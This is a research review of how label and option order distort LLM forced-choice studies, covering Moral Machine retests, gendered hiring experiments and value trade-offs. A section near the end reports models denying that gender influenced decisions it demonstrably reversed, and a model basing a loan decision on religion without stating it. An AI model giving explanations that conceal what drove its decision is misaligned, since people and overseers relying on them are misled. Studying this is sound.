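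| Llama 2 7B | 65% | 52% | 53% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 78% | 38% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 43% | 36% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 19% | 20% | 12.6% |

The comparison leaves out invalid answers, so a change from a choice to a refusal does not count as inconsistent.

Mistral's results fit an order effect better than a preference for a specific label, which is Oh and Demberg's explanation. Reversing the labels while leaving the outcomes in place changed only 10% of Mistral's choices, whereas moving the outcomes changed 78%. This pattern is close to that of a model that always picks the same position.

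Oh and Demberg also examined about 1,000 scenarios for each attribute in which the groups differed only in that attribute. They compared the original answer with the answers to a changed prompt under both label sets, and counted a flip unless all three agreed. A model flipping a coin would therefore score 75%, not 50%. The average flip rates were:

| Attribute | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
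|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 73% | 30% | 45% | 22% |
| People or pets | 88% | 36% | 56% | 16% |
| Age | 90% | 56% | 54% | 59% |
| Social status | 51% | 47% | 59% | 45% |
| Fitness | 82% | 55% | 59% | 59% |
| Gender | 80% | 66% | 67% | 70% |

Gender was the least stable attribute in every model except Llama 2, and Llama 3.1 70B's choices about it were not much more consistent than coin flips. The same model's preference for people over pets was much more stable, with only 4% of those choices flipping when the content was reversed. Mistral flipped 36% of its choices between people and pets on average, but 87% when the content was reversed, so these choices are poor evidence that it prefers people.

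### Choices with an obvious answer

To check whether the models had failed because they didn't understand the task, Oh and Demberg wrote scenarios without a dilemma, in which one case killed a group and the other spared it. In the original format, all four models made the right choice about 90% of the time or more, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 99.7% of the time.

Changing the labels still caused errors. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 91% to 53% when letters labeled the options. Llama 3 8B scored 97% with "(A)" printed before "(B)" but 48% with "(B)" first. Oh and Demberg suggest that models rarely saw "(B)" before "(A)" during training.

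They conclude that the larger models can follow the instructions but can't weigh moral values reliably. But the unstable choices could reflect indifference to gender rather than a failure of moral reasoning. Layout has the most influence when a model is nearly undecided, and a model with no preference between saving men and saving women must still pick one. Such indifference may even be desirable, since the German ethics code that bin Ahmad and Takemoto discuss calls for equal treatment of people whatever their demographic group.

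### The same biases in a task without a moral question

In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) found label and order effects in a simple comparison task. They gave GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of five countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first.

Each of 180 triplets appeared in 32 versions, one for every combination of five variables: the order of the sets, the order of the labels, whether the labels were letters or symbols, whether the question used "closer" or "farther", and whether the model had to explain its answer.

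GPT-4 picked the first of the two options 63% of the time overall. When the labels were letters, it picked "B" over "C" 74% of the time. The label effect was much smaller with symbols, but the order effect was larger. GPT-4 picked the first option 73% of the time with symbols, compared with 54% with letters. The most biased format was an ordinary one, with sets labelled A, B and C in that order and a question about which was closer. GPT-4 chose "B" 92% of the time in that format.

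Brucks and Toubia ran GPT-4 at temperature 0, so these percentages may exaggerate the underlying preference. Also, "B" was alphabetically the first of the two possible answers in their experiment but the second in the Moral Machine experiment, so the two results may not reflect the same bias toward a letter.

Asking for an explanation reduced both biases in GPT-4 but increased the order effect in GPT-3. Telling the models that the order and labels were random made almost no difference in GPT-4, and it reversed and strengthened the order effect in Llama 3.1. Taking the majority answer over all 32 versions worked. Across the triplets, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 then each chose one of the two randomly generated sets almost exactly half the time. Random answers would also produce an even split, but an additional experiment suggested that the majority answers were more accurate too.

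### Claims about values, and newer models

A forced choice shows what a model values only if the model makes the same choice when the labels and order change. If a hiring prompt always called the woman "Candidate A", for example, an apparent preference for her could be a preference for the label. Balancing labels and order across the dataset keeps this bias out of averages such as the average marginal component effect (AMCE), but not out of individual choices, so a study also needs to report flip rates, meaning how often choices reverse when the labels or order change.

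The largest retests of the Moral Machine have not reported such checks. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the original prompts and generating scenarios by the earlier method. They report a gender AMCE of 0.1 for the GPT-4o family, about the same as for people, and 0.7 for three Claude models. If the scenarios had the original imbalance, labels alone could produce an AMCE of at most 0.49, so they can't fully explain the Claude models' preference for women.

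Their results on passengers and pedestrians are harder to interpret. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers by 0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians by 0.7. If passengers always appeared under the same label, as in the original scenarios, a change in which label the model preferred could produce the same reversal as a change in its values.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the comparison to 75 model configurations. A tenfold increase in size brought a model's nine AMCEs about 21% closer to people's. Some of that improvement could come from larger models being less affected by labels, which would also explain why their results vary less. Takemoto acknowledges that other prompts might change the numbers but expects the trend to hold.

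No published study appears to have repeated Oh and Demberg's label changes on the leading models of late 2026. In Huang's neutral-label test on other dilemmas, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had label and order effects of at most 0.06, so the large effects in Llama 2 are a poor guide to these models. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), however, tested five models on trade-offs between moral principles and found strong order effects. Reversing the order changed the ranking or made it inconsistent in 26 of 30 comparisons.

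A model's choices may not follow a single ranking. Suppose a model prefers outcome X to Y 70% of the time and Y to Z 80% of the time. If its choices came from one ranking plus independent random noise, it should prefer X to Z at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset tested, including Moral Machine choices by OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The violations remained even with a constant prompt and presentation order, so balancing the layout may still leave several conflicting preferences.

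## Choosing between a male-named and a female-named job applicant

In the Moral Machine scenarios, a preference for a label could be mistaken for a preference for women. The same mistake could happen in hiring, where companies already use models to screen applications. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between a male-named and a female-named applicant, and measured label and order effects. All 22 models favoured women, but the average preference for the first-listed applicant was about twice as large.

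### How the name swap works

Rozado had 13 of the models write ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions, with instructions to leave out names and gender clues. In each trial, a model read one job description and two CVs for that profession, one headed with a man's name and the other with a woman's, and explained which candidate was more qualified. GPT-4o-mini extracted the chosen candidate's name from the explanation. The tested model then judged the same two CVs again in a new conversation, with the names swapped.

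Suppose that CV P is better than CV Q and comes first both times. The table shows whom three simple habits would choose:

| Names | Always picks the better CV | Always picks the woman | Always picks the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan on P, Mark on Q | Susan | Susan | Susan |
| Mark on P, Susan on Q | Mark | Susan | Mark |

If a model judges only the CVs, it will choose one woman and one man when it sees the same pair twice with the names swapped. If it chooses more women overall, the names must be the cause. A single pair can't show whether the model prefers the better CV or the one listed first. But over hundreds of randomly drawn pairs, the better CV should be listed second about as often as first, so if the model chooses the first CV much more often, that suggests an order effect.

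The planned total was 30,800 decisions (22 models × 70 professions × 10 job descriptions × 2 versions). About 0.4% were invalid, for instance because the model refused to choose, which left 30,690.

### Results of the six experiments

The figures below come from Rozado, except those in the last column, which are calculated from the published percentages. Cohen's h appears twice because the published value compares the two shares with each other, while the value in the last column uses an even split as the baseline.

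| Experiment | What changed | Result | Published h | h from 50% (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gendered names | Women chosen in 56.9% of cases | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 1, by order | Same data | First-listed chosen in 63.5% | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 2 | Names plus a field stating the gender | Women chosen in 58.9% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 3 | Men called "Candidate A", women "Candidate B" | "Candidate A" chosen in 52.3% | 0.09 | 0.05 |
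| 4 | The same labels, alternated between genders | Parity | – | – |
| 5 | Each CV rated alone from 1 to 10 | Women 8.65, men 8.61 | – | – |
| 6 | Pronouns added to one of the two names | Candidate with pronouns chosen in 53.0% | 0.12 | 0.06 |

In Experiment 1, the models chose women more often than men in every profession, although the difference for carpenters was not statistically significant. Larger models were no less biased than smaller ones, and reasoning models were not consistently more or less biased than other models. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of trials, an average of 1.14 times per pair of trials. In at least 14% of pairs, therefore, they chose the woman both times, switching to the other CV when the names were swapped.

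Rozado drew names at random from lists of 110 men's and 110 women's names, so no single name could account for the result, but the lists were not matched on what the names suggest about age or background. Experiment 2 helps separate gender from these associations because it added a gender field (e.g. "Gender: Female"), which does not indicate age or background. Adding the field increased the preference for women by two points, though part of that increase may come from clarifying the gender of applicants with ambiguous names such as Jordan.

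The pronouns in Experiment 6 always matched the name, and listing them helped both men and women. If they had worked only as another gender cue, they should have helped women and hurt men. The models may associate listed pronouns with something they favour, or they may slightly favour any candidate whose name comes with extra text. Adding a neutral detail such as a middle initial would have tested the second possibility. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) found higher salary estimates for male versions of the same résumés, but it changed the pronouns together with the name and title, so it can't isolate the effect of pronouns either.

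### What masking the names can show

In Experiment 3, the models had no information about the candidates' gender, but the men were always labeled "Candidate A". The models chose the men 52.3% of the time, entirely because of that label. Twelve of the 22 models significantly preferred "Candidate A", and two preferred "Candidate B".

Alternating the labels in Experiment 4 removed the gap in every model. This was almost inevitable, because the CVs contained no intentional gender clues and "male" and "female" had become arbitrary tags in Rozado's records. Rozado calls the experiment a sanity check, and it confirms that the procedure wasn't favouring one group by accident, but it doesn't show that masking names would make a real hiring process neutral.

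The same caution applies to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on 60 Japanese-format résumés. Replacing the names with a placeholder removed nearly all of the preference for women. But the male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so replacing it made them identical.

Real résumés contain clues to gender besides the name. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes a PNAS study in which a classifier identified the intended gender of AI-written résumés with 81% accuracy after the researchers removed direct references to gender. A hiring model might use some of the same clues.

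Masking can also lead to refusals. Hoffstedde and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused 42% of requests when a privacy filter had replaced the names. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender is simpler, but it made no meaningful difference overall. With that instruction, the preference for women fell somewhat in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but rose in Llama 3.3 70B.

### How order and gender combine

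Rozado reports the gender and order results separately. If women came first in half the trials, the two totals are enough to estimate how often the models chose the woman when she was listed first and when she was listed second.

The paper does not report how often each gender came first, but the method it describes suggests an even split. Rozado swapped the names between the two CVs and used the same temperature for "both gender orders" of each pair. If the CVs stayed in place, each gender came first exactly once per pair, apart from the few invalid answers.

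Write p₊ for a woman's chance of winning when she comes first and p₋ for her chance when she comes second. With an even split:

(p₊ + p₋) / 2 = 0.569

(p₊ + 1 − p₋) / 2 = 0.635

The second equation holds because the first-listed candidate wins either when a woman comes first and wins or when she comes second and loses. Solving the two gives these derived figures, which Rozado did not publish:

| Listed first | Woman wins | Man wins |
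|---|---|---|
| Woman | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| Man | 43.4% | 56.6% |

In the notation used for flip pairs, the stance z is 0.14 in favour of women and the order bias b is 0.27. Moving from second to first place raises any candidate's chance by 27 points, while having a woman's name instead of a man's in the same position raises it by about 14. An employer who always listed men first would therefore see women win 43% of the time, and could easily conclude that the models discriminated against women.

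These estimates don't depend much on an exactly even split. If women had been listed first in 55% of trials, they would have been chosen 69% of the time when listed first and 43% when listed second. If they had been listed first in 45%, the figures would be 73% and 44%.

The table shows averages across 22 models and may not match any single model. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking favoured the second-listed candidate, so a woman had a better chance with that model when she was listed second. The other 21 models significantly favoured the first-listed candidate.

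### Whether the statistics hold up

The published h of 0.28 compares 56.9% with 43.1%. This is a reasonable measure of how much swapping the names changes a CV's chance of being chosen, but it overstates how far the models are from treating men and women equally. Measuring that requires comparing 56.9% with 50%, which gives an h of 0.14. Rozado describes the effect as small to medium, but 0.14 is below Cohen's threshold for a small effect. Comparing with 50% also halves the order effect, from 0.55 to 0.27.

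Rozado's significance test, a two-proportion z-test with z = 33.99, has a related problem. The published totals give that value only if the women's and men's shares come from two independent samples of 30,690 decisions each. But both shares come from the same decisions, since choosing one applicant means rejecting the other. Testing the women's share against 50% gives z = 24.0, smaller by a factor of √2.

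Both versions of the test treat the decisions as independent, although all the models judged CVs from the same pool of 700. Each job description received up to 44 answers, from 22 models and two versions. In a very pessimistic case, those 44 answers would carry no more information than one, so the effective sample would be about 700 and z would fall to 3.6. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in 10,000.

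Showing each pair twice probably makes the estimate more precise than the usual formula suggests. When a model chooses the same CV both times, it chooses one woman and one man, which keeps the totals for women and men close to even. A better test would compare the number of pairs in which the woman won twice with the number in which the man won twice. The paper doesn't report those counts.

None of this changes the main conclusion that these models favoured women on these CVs, but it makes the published p-value, around 10⁻²⁵², meaningless as a measure of confidence. A claim about language models in general would rest on 22 models from a few developers, and many of those models were probably trained on similar text.

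Later studies have handled repeated answers more carefully. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, sent each model 9,450 requests about 70 kinds of decision and used the 70 decisions as the sample. Hoffstedde and colleagues used a mixed model, a type of regression that let average scores differ between résumés, models and name pairs. Their regression did not let the gender gap differ between models, so its margin of error may be too narrow for a claim about models they didn't test.

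### Why single ratings showed almost no gap

In Experiment 5, the models rated women only 0.04 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.09, well below the conventional 0.2 for a small effect. When the same models had to choose between a man and a woman, they chose the woman more often, by nearly 14 percentage points.

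Rozado argues that a bias can stay hidden when a model judges one CV at a time and appear when it compares two. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, make a similar argument based on psychological research on people. GPT-4 showed little bias in yes-or-no decisions about individuals but more when it had to divide two roles between two people, for example by suggesting that women study humanities and men study science. This supports Rozado's point about comparisons, but because the choices followed stereotypes, it doesn't predict a general preference for women.

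Outside hiring, models were also easier to sway in direct comparisons than when they scored each answer separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote answers that four models had judged worse than a rival answer, making them sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of the models' choices in direct comparisons but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. When two answers were of equal quality, their separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but the models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, even though the prompt allowed it.

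This suggests two ways that a comparison could increase a gender gap. It could reveal a slight preference that a rating may be too coarse to register, as when both candidates get 8.5. It could also exaggerate that preference, because a forced choice doesn't allow a tie and a slight preference can decide the winner. Havinga found an extreme case in the model clef-flash, which had to guess whether a boy or a girl had written phrases that contained no gender clue. It gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59, but when its top answer was either "girl" or "boy", it chose "girl" 89% of the time.

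Low temperatures should have this effect too, since they favour the most likely answer. Rozado chose temperatures at random between 0 and 1. The models tended to choose women more often at lower temperatures, but the correlation (−0.37) was not statistically significant.

The second possibility is that seeing two candidates together makes gender matter more. A rough calculation from the ratings gives this some support. If the ratings followed a bell curve and the models always chose the higher-rated candidate, a d of 0.09 would lead them to choose women no more than about 54% of the time, but they did so 56.9% of the time. However, this prediction would also be too low if the ratings were too coarse to capture the models' full preference.

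Experiment 5 can't settle the question, because it changed more than the format. The rating prompt printed in Rozado's 2025 preprint of the same title has no job description and is about "overall suitability for a professional role". The models may have favoured women for particular jobs without rating them higher as professionals in general. A cleaner test would have included the job description in both tasks, or had the models rate both candidates in the same prompt.

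Rozado reports that the difference in ratings was highly significant across all models (t = 16.14) but not significant for any single model. If all the tests had used the same paired ratings, at least one of the 22 models would have had a t of at least 3.4 (16.14/√22), which is significant even after correcting for the number of tests. The tests for single models may have grouped the ratings differently, so they are weak evidence that each model rates men and women equally.

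Hoffstedde and colleagues found a clear gap when models rated applicants one at a time. Their prompts named a specific job, such as finance manager or nurse, and the models scored women 0.16 points higher out of ten, about four times the difference Rozado found. The gap was largest in GPT-4o, which was also one of Rozado's 22 models. The two studies also used different résumés and languages, so naming the job may not explain the larger gap. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a larger experiment, with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which leading models also favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

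Rating candidates one at a time would therefore probably reduce the bias without removing it, and would produce many ties that the employer would still have to break. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, propose a compromise in which the model reasons about each text separately before comparing them. This reduced biased preferences on a benchmark designed to mislead automated judges, but the benchmark did not involve job applicants.

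### The effect of closely matched CVs

Rozado generated all the CVs with similar prompts, and the average rating was about 8.6, between "very good" and "excellent". So many pairs were probably close to a tie, where an irrelevant feature has the most influence.

The derived win rates can illustrate how much this matters. On the log-odds scale, a woman's name is worth about 0.30 and first place about 0.57. Leaving order aside, suppose that a model prefers one CV to another by a given amount and that the names shift this preference by 0.30 in either direction:

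| Preference for the CV (log-odds) | Wins with a woman's name | Wins with a man's name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 42.6% | 14.9 points |
| 2 | 90.9% | 84.6% | 6.3 points |
| 4 | 98.7% | 97.6% | 1.1 points |

Rozado didn't test candidates of unequal quality. If the names had the same effect whatever the quality of the CVs, gender would rarely decide between a strong candidate and a weak one. Rozado points out that employers often choose between finalists with similar qualifications. The experiment may be fairly realistic for those choices, but it is a poorer guide to the first round of screening, when applicants differ more.

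Some models may also have recognised their own writing style, since 13 of the 22 judges had written the CVs. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang discuss models' tendency to favour text that resembles their own output. This preference couldn't create the gender gap, because each CV appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's name. It could make the gap smaller by giving a model a reason besides the name to prefer one CV.

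### Women's share of each profession

The models chose women more often in professions where women make up a larger share of workers. Across the 70 professions, the correlation between women's share of workers and how often the models chose them was 0.48, with a 95% interval of about 0.28 to 0.64, so the relationship is unlikely to be chance. Women's share of workers, taken mainly from US labour statistics, accounts for about 23% of the variation in how often the models chose them.

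Rozado suggests that the models may be applying stereotypes about who does which job. This can't explain the overall preference for women, because a model that only followed stereotypes would have favoured men in male-dominated professions, and on average the models favoured women there too. The results look more like a general preference for women whose strength varies by profession. Similarity between the CVs could also have contributed, if pairs in female-dominated professions happened to be harder to tell apart.

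A general preference for one gender and a link between gender and profession can occur separately. In the PNAS study, according to Bot Mutiny, the average gender gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women were disadvantaged in some male-dominated occupations and favoured in some female-dominated ones. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) reports that the models' salary recommendations also reflected inequalities in the labour market.

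## Choosing between a man and a woman outside hiring

In Rozado's CV experiment, being chosen was always good for the applicant, so the models may have favoured women or may just have been more inclined to name a woman when they had to name someone. To help separate these explanations, Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in 24 scenarios. The chosen person gains something in half of the scenarios and loses out in the other half.

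The Manhattan Institute, a US think tank whose stated aims include economic opportunity and individual liberty, published the report in January 2026. Rozado also released the prompts and every answer.

### Good outcomes and bad outcomes

The 12 favourable scenarios include a promotion, a mortgage, a university place, custody of a child and an organ transplant. The 12 unfavourable ones include a layoff, an eviction, a deportation and blame for a failed project. Ten of the models wrote 50 documents for each scenario, such as application letters or managers' reports. A header on each document gave a name and a gender. Every model judged 50 pairs of documents per scenario and then judged them again with the genders swapped, which produced about 24,000 decisions each for the favourable and unfavourable scenarios.

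| Result | Share | Published h | h from 50% (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women chosen, good outcomes | 56.4% | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Women chosen, good outcomes, no gender field | 54.1% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Women chosen, bad outcomes | 48.7% | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| First-listed chosen, good outcomes | 57.2% | 0.29 | 0.14 |

As in the CV paper, the published values of Cohen's h compare the two shares with each other, so they are twice as large as values that compare one share with an even split.

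For good outcomes, most of the models favoured women by a statistically significant margin. The difference was significant in ten of the twelve scenarios, and both exceptions were medical (the transplant and a decision about whom to treat first). In those two, the medical reports may make clear which patient is more urgent, leaving little room for gender to affect the choice. Counting how often the models chose the same patient's report in both versions would test this explanation. Rozado reports only averages, but anyone could make this count from the released answers.

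The order effect was about as large as the gender effect. Each gender was listed first in half of the planned decisions, so the two totals imply that the woman was chosen 63.6% of the time when listed first and 49.2% when listed second.

The models chose women for bad outcomes, such as layoffs and evictions, 48.7% of the time. If they only favoured women, that share should have been about 44%. The models may also have a tendency to name the woman whatever the outcome. Favouring women would raise their share of good outcomes and lower their share of bad ones, while the naming tendency would raise both. If the two effects simply add, the published figures imply that favouring women shifts the shares by about 3.9 percentage points and the naming tendency by about 2.6.

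That calculation assumes that the two kinds of scenario differ only in whether the outcome is good, but the scenarios also used different documents. The choice may have been easier in the unfavourable scenarios, perhaps because one employee's record was plainly worse. The order effect was also weak or absent in those scenarios, which fits this explanation, since irrelevant features have less influence when a model strongly favours one option. A better test would show the same two reports twice, asking once whom to promote and once whom to pass over.

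Among the unfavourable scenarios, only disputes between partners showed a significant gender difference, with the models blaming the man more often. This scenario alone could account for the overall average. If the other eleven had been even, blaming the man in about 66% of disputes would have produced the same average.

A parallel experiment varied ethnicity instead of gender. Most models showed no significant differences between Black, white, Asian and Hispanic candidates. Across all models, white candidates received good outcomes slightly less often, but that difference disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field and left only the names. Bad outcomes did not differ significantly by ethnicity.

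Because models wrote all the documents, the results may not apply to real ones. Rozado notes that men and women may describe their accomplishments differently in real university applications, and the experiment could not measure the effect of such differences.

### Disputes between partners

An older study, *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (2024), found a similar preference in relationship conflicts. Levy, Adler and colleagues asked 13 models who was right in 29 disagreements between married partners, over matters such as childcare, money and sex. They drew the partners' names from lists of ten women's, ten men's and ten gender-neutral names, and tested each pairing in both orders.

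All 13 models sided with women most often, then with people with neutral names, and least often with men. The published bias score B runs from −2 to +2, and the woman's share of wins against a man is (2 + B)/4. By this formula, Llama 2 70B sided with the woman 55% of the time, GPT-4o 60%, GPT-3.5-turbo 66%, and text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, 82%.

This agrees with Rozado's exception, even though the two studies asked opposite questions. One asked who was right, so favouring the woman meant naming her, while the other asked who was at fault, so favouring her meant naming the man. A habit of naming women can't explain both results.

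Levy and colleagues also concluded that safety training reduces the bias, based mainly on a fall in scores across three successive OpenAI models. Those models differed in other ways, and the rest of the sample doesn't support the conclusion. The seven models with reported safety training had an average overall bias of 0.38, compared with 0.33 for the four models from other developers without it.

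In 16 of the disagreements, one partner had a traditionally male role, and the models tended to side with the other partner whatever the names. Levy and colleagues interpret this as a reversal of traditional stereotypes. However, in one of these scenarios the partner in the male role comes home drunk and wants sex, and the other does not, so a model could side with the other partner for reasons unrelated to gender. The preference for women's names is better evidence of a gender effect, because swapping the names left the rest of the story unchanged.

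Newer models have shown a similar asymmetry in how they explain and rate behaviour. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) compared models' responses to conflicts that differed only in the gender of the person who behaved badly. The ten models described men's conduct in more punitive terms than the same conduct by women, according to *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026).

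Bolzoni and Capraro themselves asked ten models whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), 50 times for each version. Six models rated abusing a man as more acceptable than abusing a woman:

| Model | Abuse of a woman | Abuse of a man |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 |
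| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 |

Claude Fable 5 also refused to answer 16 times when the victim of abuse was a woman and never when the victim was a man. Three other models each gave the same rating in every version, either always 1 or always 7. This is only weak evidence of neutrality, because the limits of the scale can hide a difference. The 50 repetitions also provide little evidence about other dilemmas, because they all used the same scenario.

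Havinga tested six models on five scenarios, including a pandemic and a kidnapped child, and all six rated violence against men as more acceptable than violence against women. When the violence served no purpose, the average gaps for harassment, abuse and torture shrank to between −0.02 and +0.22 points. The large gaps therefore occur in an unusual kind of dilemma, where there is a strong reason to approve of something the model would normally reject.

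### How an average can hide reversals

The 48.7% figure for bad outcomes is close to parity, but it does not show how often a person's gender changed the decision. Suppose two models each judge 1,000 pairs of documents twice, with the genders swapped the second time. In this invented example, both models choose women 48.7% of the time:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same document both times | 974 | 674 |
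| Chose the woman both times | 0 | 150 |
| Chose the man both times | 26 | 176 |
| Women's share of all choices | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Pairs in which the swap changed the chosen document | 2.6% | 32.6% |

As with the CVs, when the model chose the same document both times, the woman won once and the man won once. The women's share is therefore 50% plus half the difference between the share of pairs in which the woman won twice and the share in which the man did. Pairs the woman won twice cancel out pairs the man won twice, even when there are many of both. Model B, for instance, might favour women in custody cases and men in budget decisions and still look almost neutral overall.

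Some reversals would happen even if gender had no effect, because models sample their answers. To measure that background rate, Havinga sent each request twice to Jev, a commercial model built to return decisions instead of text. Jev's answer changed on 135 of 9,450 identical requests.

Havinga's main test covered yes-or-no decisions about loans, transplants, visas and similar matters. Changing the person from a man to a woman altered 34 to 110 of each model's 3,150 answers. Most of the changes favoured women, but pplx-decider's went in both directions. Five of the six models gave women a significantly higher probability of a favourable answer, although the average difference was at most 1.5 percentage points.

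Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, counted reversals in choices between competing values. Their benchmark contains 3,600 decisions in Chinese about family, education, work and public life. In each one, two people propose courses of action that put different values first, such as security or independence. They labelled the first person a man and the second a woman, then swapped the labels without changing the proposals. They also presented every decision in both orders and set the temperature to 0.

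The middle two columns below are derived from the published percentages, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Swap changed the decision | Woman's proposal won both times | Man's proposal won both times | Woman's proposal chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4% | 6.2% | 1.1% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.6% | 5.4% | 0.2% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.4% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 54.6% |
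| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0% | 7.9% | 0.2% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.9% | 7.7% | 2.2% | 52.7% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5.7% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 52.1% |

Qwen3-Max and Llama 3 8B chose the woman's proposal almost equally often, but swapping the genders changed nearly twice as many of Llama's decisions. Some of Llama's changes favoured men, which partly cancelled out those that favoured women.

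Not all of these reversals show a preference for one gender. Liu and colleagues also compared a version in which both people were men with one in which both were women. A gender preference can't favour either proposal in these versions, yet the change altered 8.5% of Llama 3 8B's decisions, almost as many as the swap. When a decision was close, any change in wording may have been enough to alter it. The evidence of a gender preference is much stronger for Qwen3-14B, because the same comparison altered only 3.3% of its decisions, compared with 9.4% for the swap, and nearly all of the swap's reversals favoured the woman's proposal.

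Reversals were slightly more common when the two values were similar and when the consequences were severe. Gender seems to have decided some close cases, but each model's overall ranking of the values hardly changed.

### Models that deny the influence of gender

Liu and colleagues also required each model to classify gender's influence on its decision as direct, indirect or absent. When the swap reversed the decision, they counted a denial if the model had answered "No Influence" in at least one of the two versions. The share of reversals counted as denials was 100% for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max, 98% for Qwen3-14B, 97% for Qwen2.5-7B and 77% for GLM-4 9B.

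The two Llama models denied any influence in only 5% to 7% of reversals, because they usually reported an indirect one. A model that reported an indirect influence every time would also have a low denial rate, so the low rate doesn't show that the Llama models understood their own decisions better. A proper test would compare a model's reports on decisions that changed with its reports on decisions that did not.

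A denial isn't necessarily a lie, either, because the model gets only one version of the question and can't check what it would have chosen in the other. Liu and colleagues examined a sample of 1,033 explanations that accompanied denials, and most attributed the choice to the situation, the merits of the proposal or a general value. Such an explanation may plausibly justify the decision without describing what caused it.

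Asking about gender might have made the models more sensitive to it. To check, Liu and colleagues removed the question for Qwen3-Max, and the share of decisions that changed with the swap rose from 5.6% to 7.4%. The question therefore didn't cause the effect in this model, and may have slightly reduced it.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* looked for a less direct kind of denial, in which a model's written reasoning does not give gender as a reason. Its experiments asked seven models to approve or reject individual applicants, and changed details such as the name or pronouns. An effect counted as unstated if the models cited the changed detail in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. For loans, five models had unstated gender effects of 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points in favour of women. For university admissions, three had effects of 2.6 to 6.0 points, also in favour of women.

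In one example from the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the applicant's debt as a serious obstacle in one case, but decided that good credit outweighed the debt in the other. It did not mention religion in either explanation, so someone who read only one of them would have no reason to suspect that religion had mattered.

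Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' demographics much more openly than the other models, sometimes to dismiss them as irrelevant, but it still showed one of the five unstated gender effects on loan decisions. Reading a model's reasoning can reveal some biases, but finding the rest requires changing applicants' demographic details and comparing the decisions.

### Choosing whom to save or harm

Unlike most of these experiments, *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas* (Xu, Zhu and Yan, 2026) gave the models almost no relevant information about each person. It presented nine models with four dilemmas about three strangers who differed only in characteristics such as gender, age, race or clothing. In two dilemmas, the models chose whom to help, by offering a lift on a snowy night or a place in a rescue boat. In the other two, they chose whom to harm, by throwing someone out of a falling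 balloon or hitting someone with a car whose brakes had failed.

The gender version offered a masculine, a feminine and an androgynous person, so it was not a two-option choice. The study tested seven characteristics, individually and in all 21 possible pairs. Of its 50,400 trials, 1,800 tested gender alone, with 50 for each model in each dilemma.

The four closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, tended to choose the feminine person and avoid the androgynous one. The five open-weight models showed no strong gender preference. In the dilemmas about harm, both groups of models rarely chose the feminine person, which fits the ratings of violence. The models had only gender to base a choice on, so the results can't show how much gender would matter if one person were injured or closer to the boat.

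In many replies, the model chose nobody, especially when the three people differed in gender, skin colour or race. The preference figures exclude these replies, although declining to choose a victim by gender is arguably the best answer. Xu and colleagues also don't report shuffling the order of the three people, so the order could explain part of a preference.

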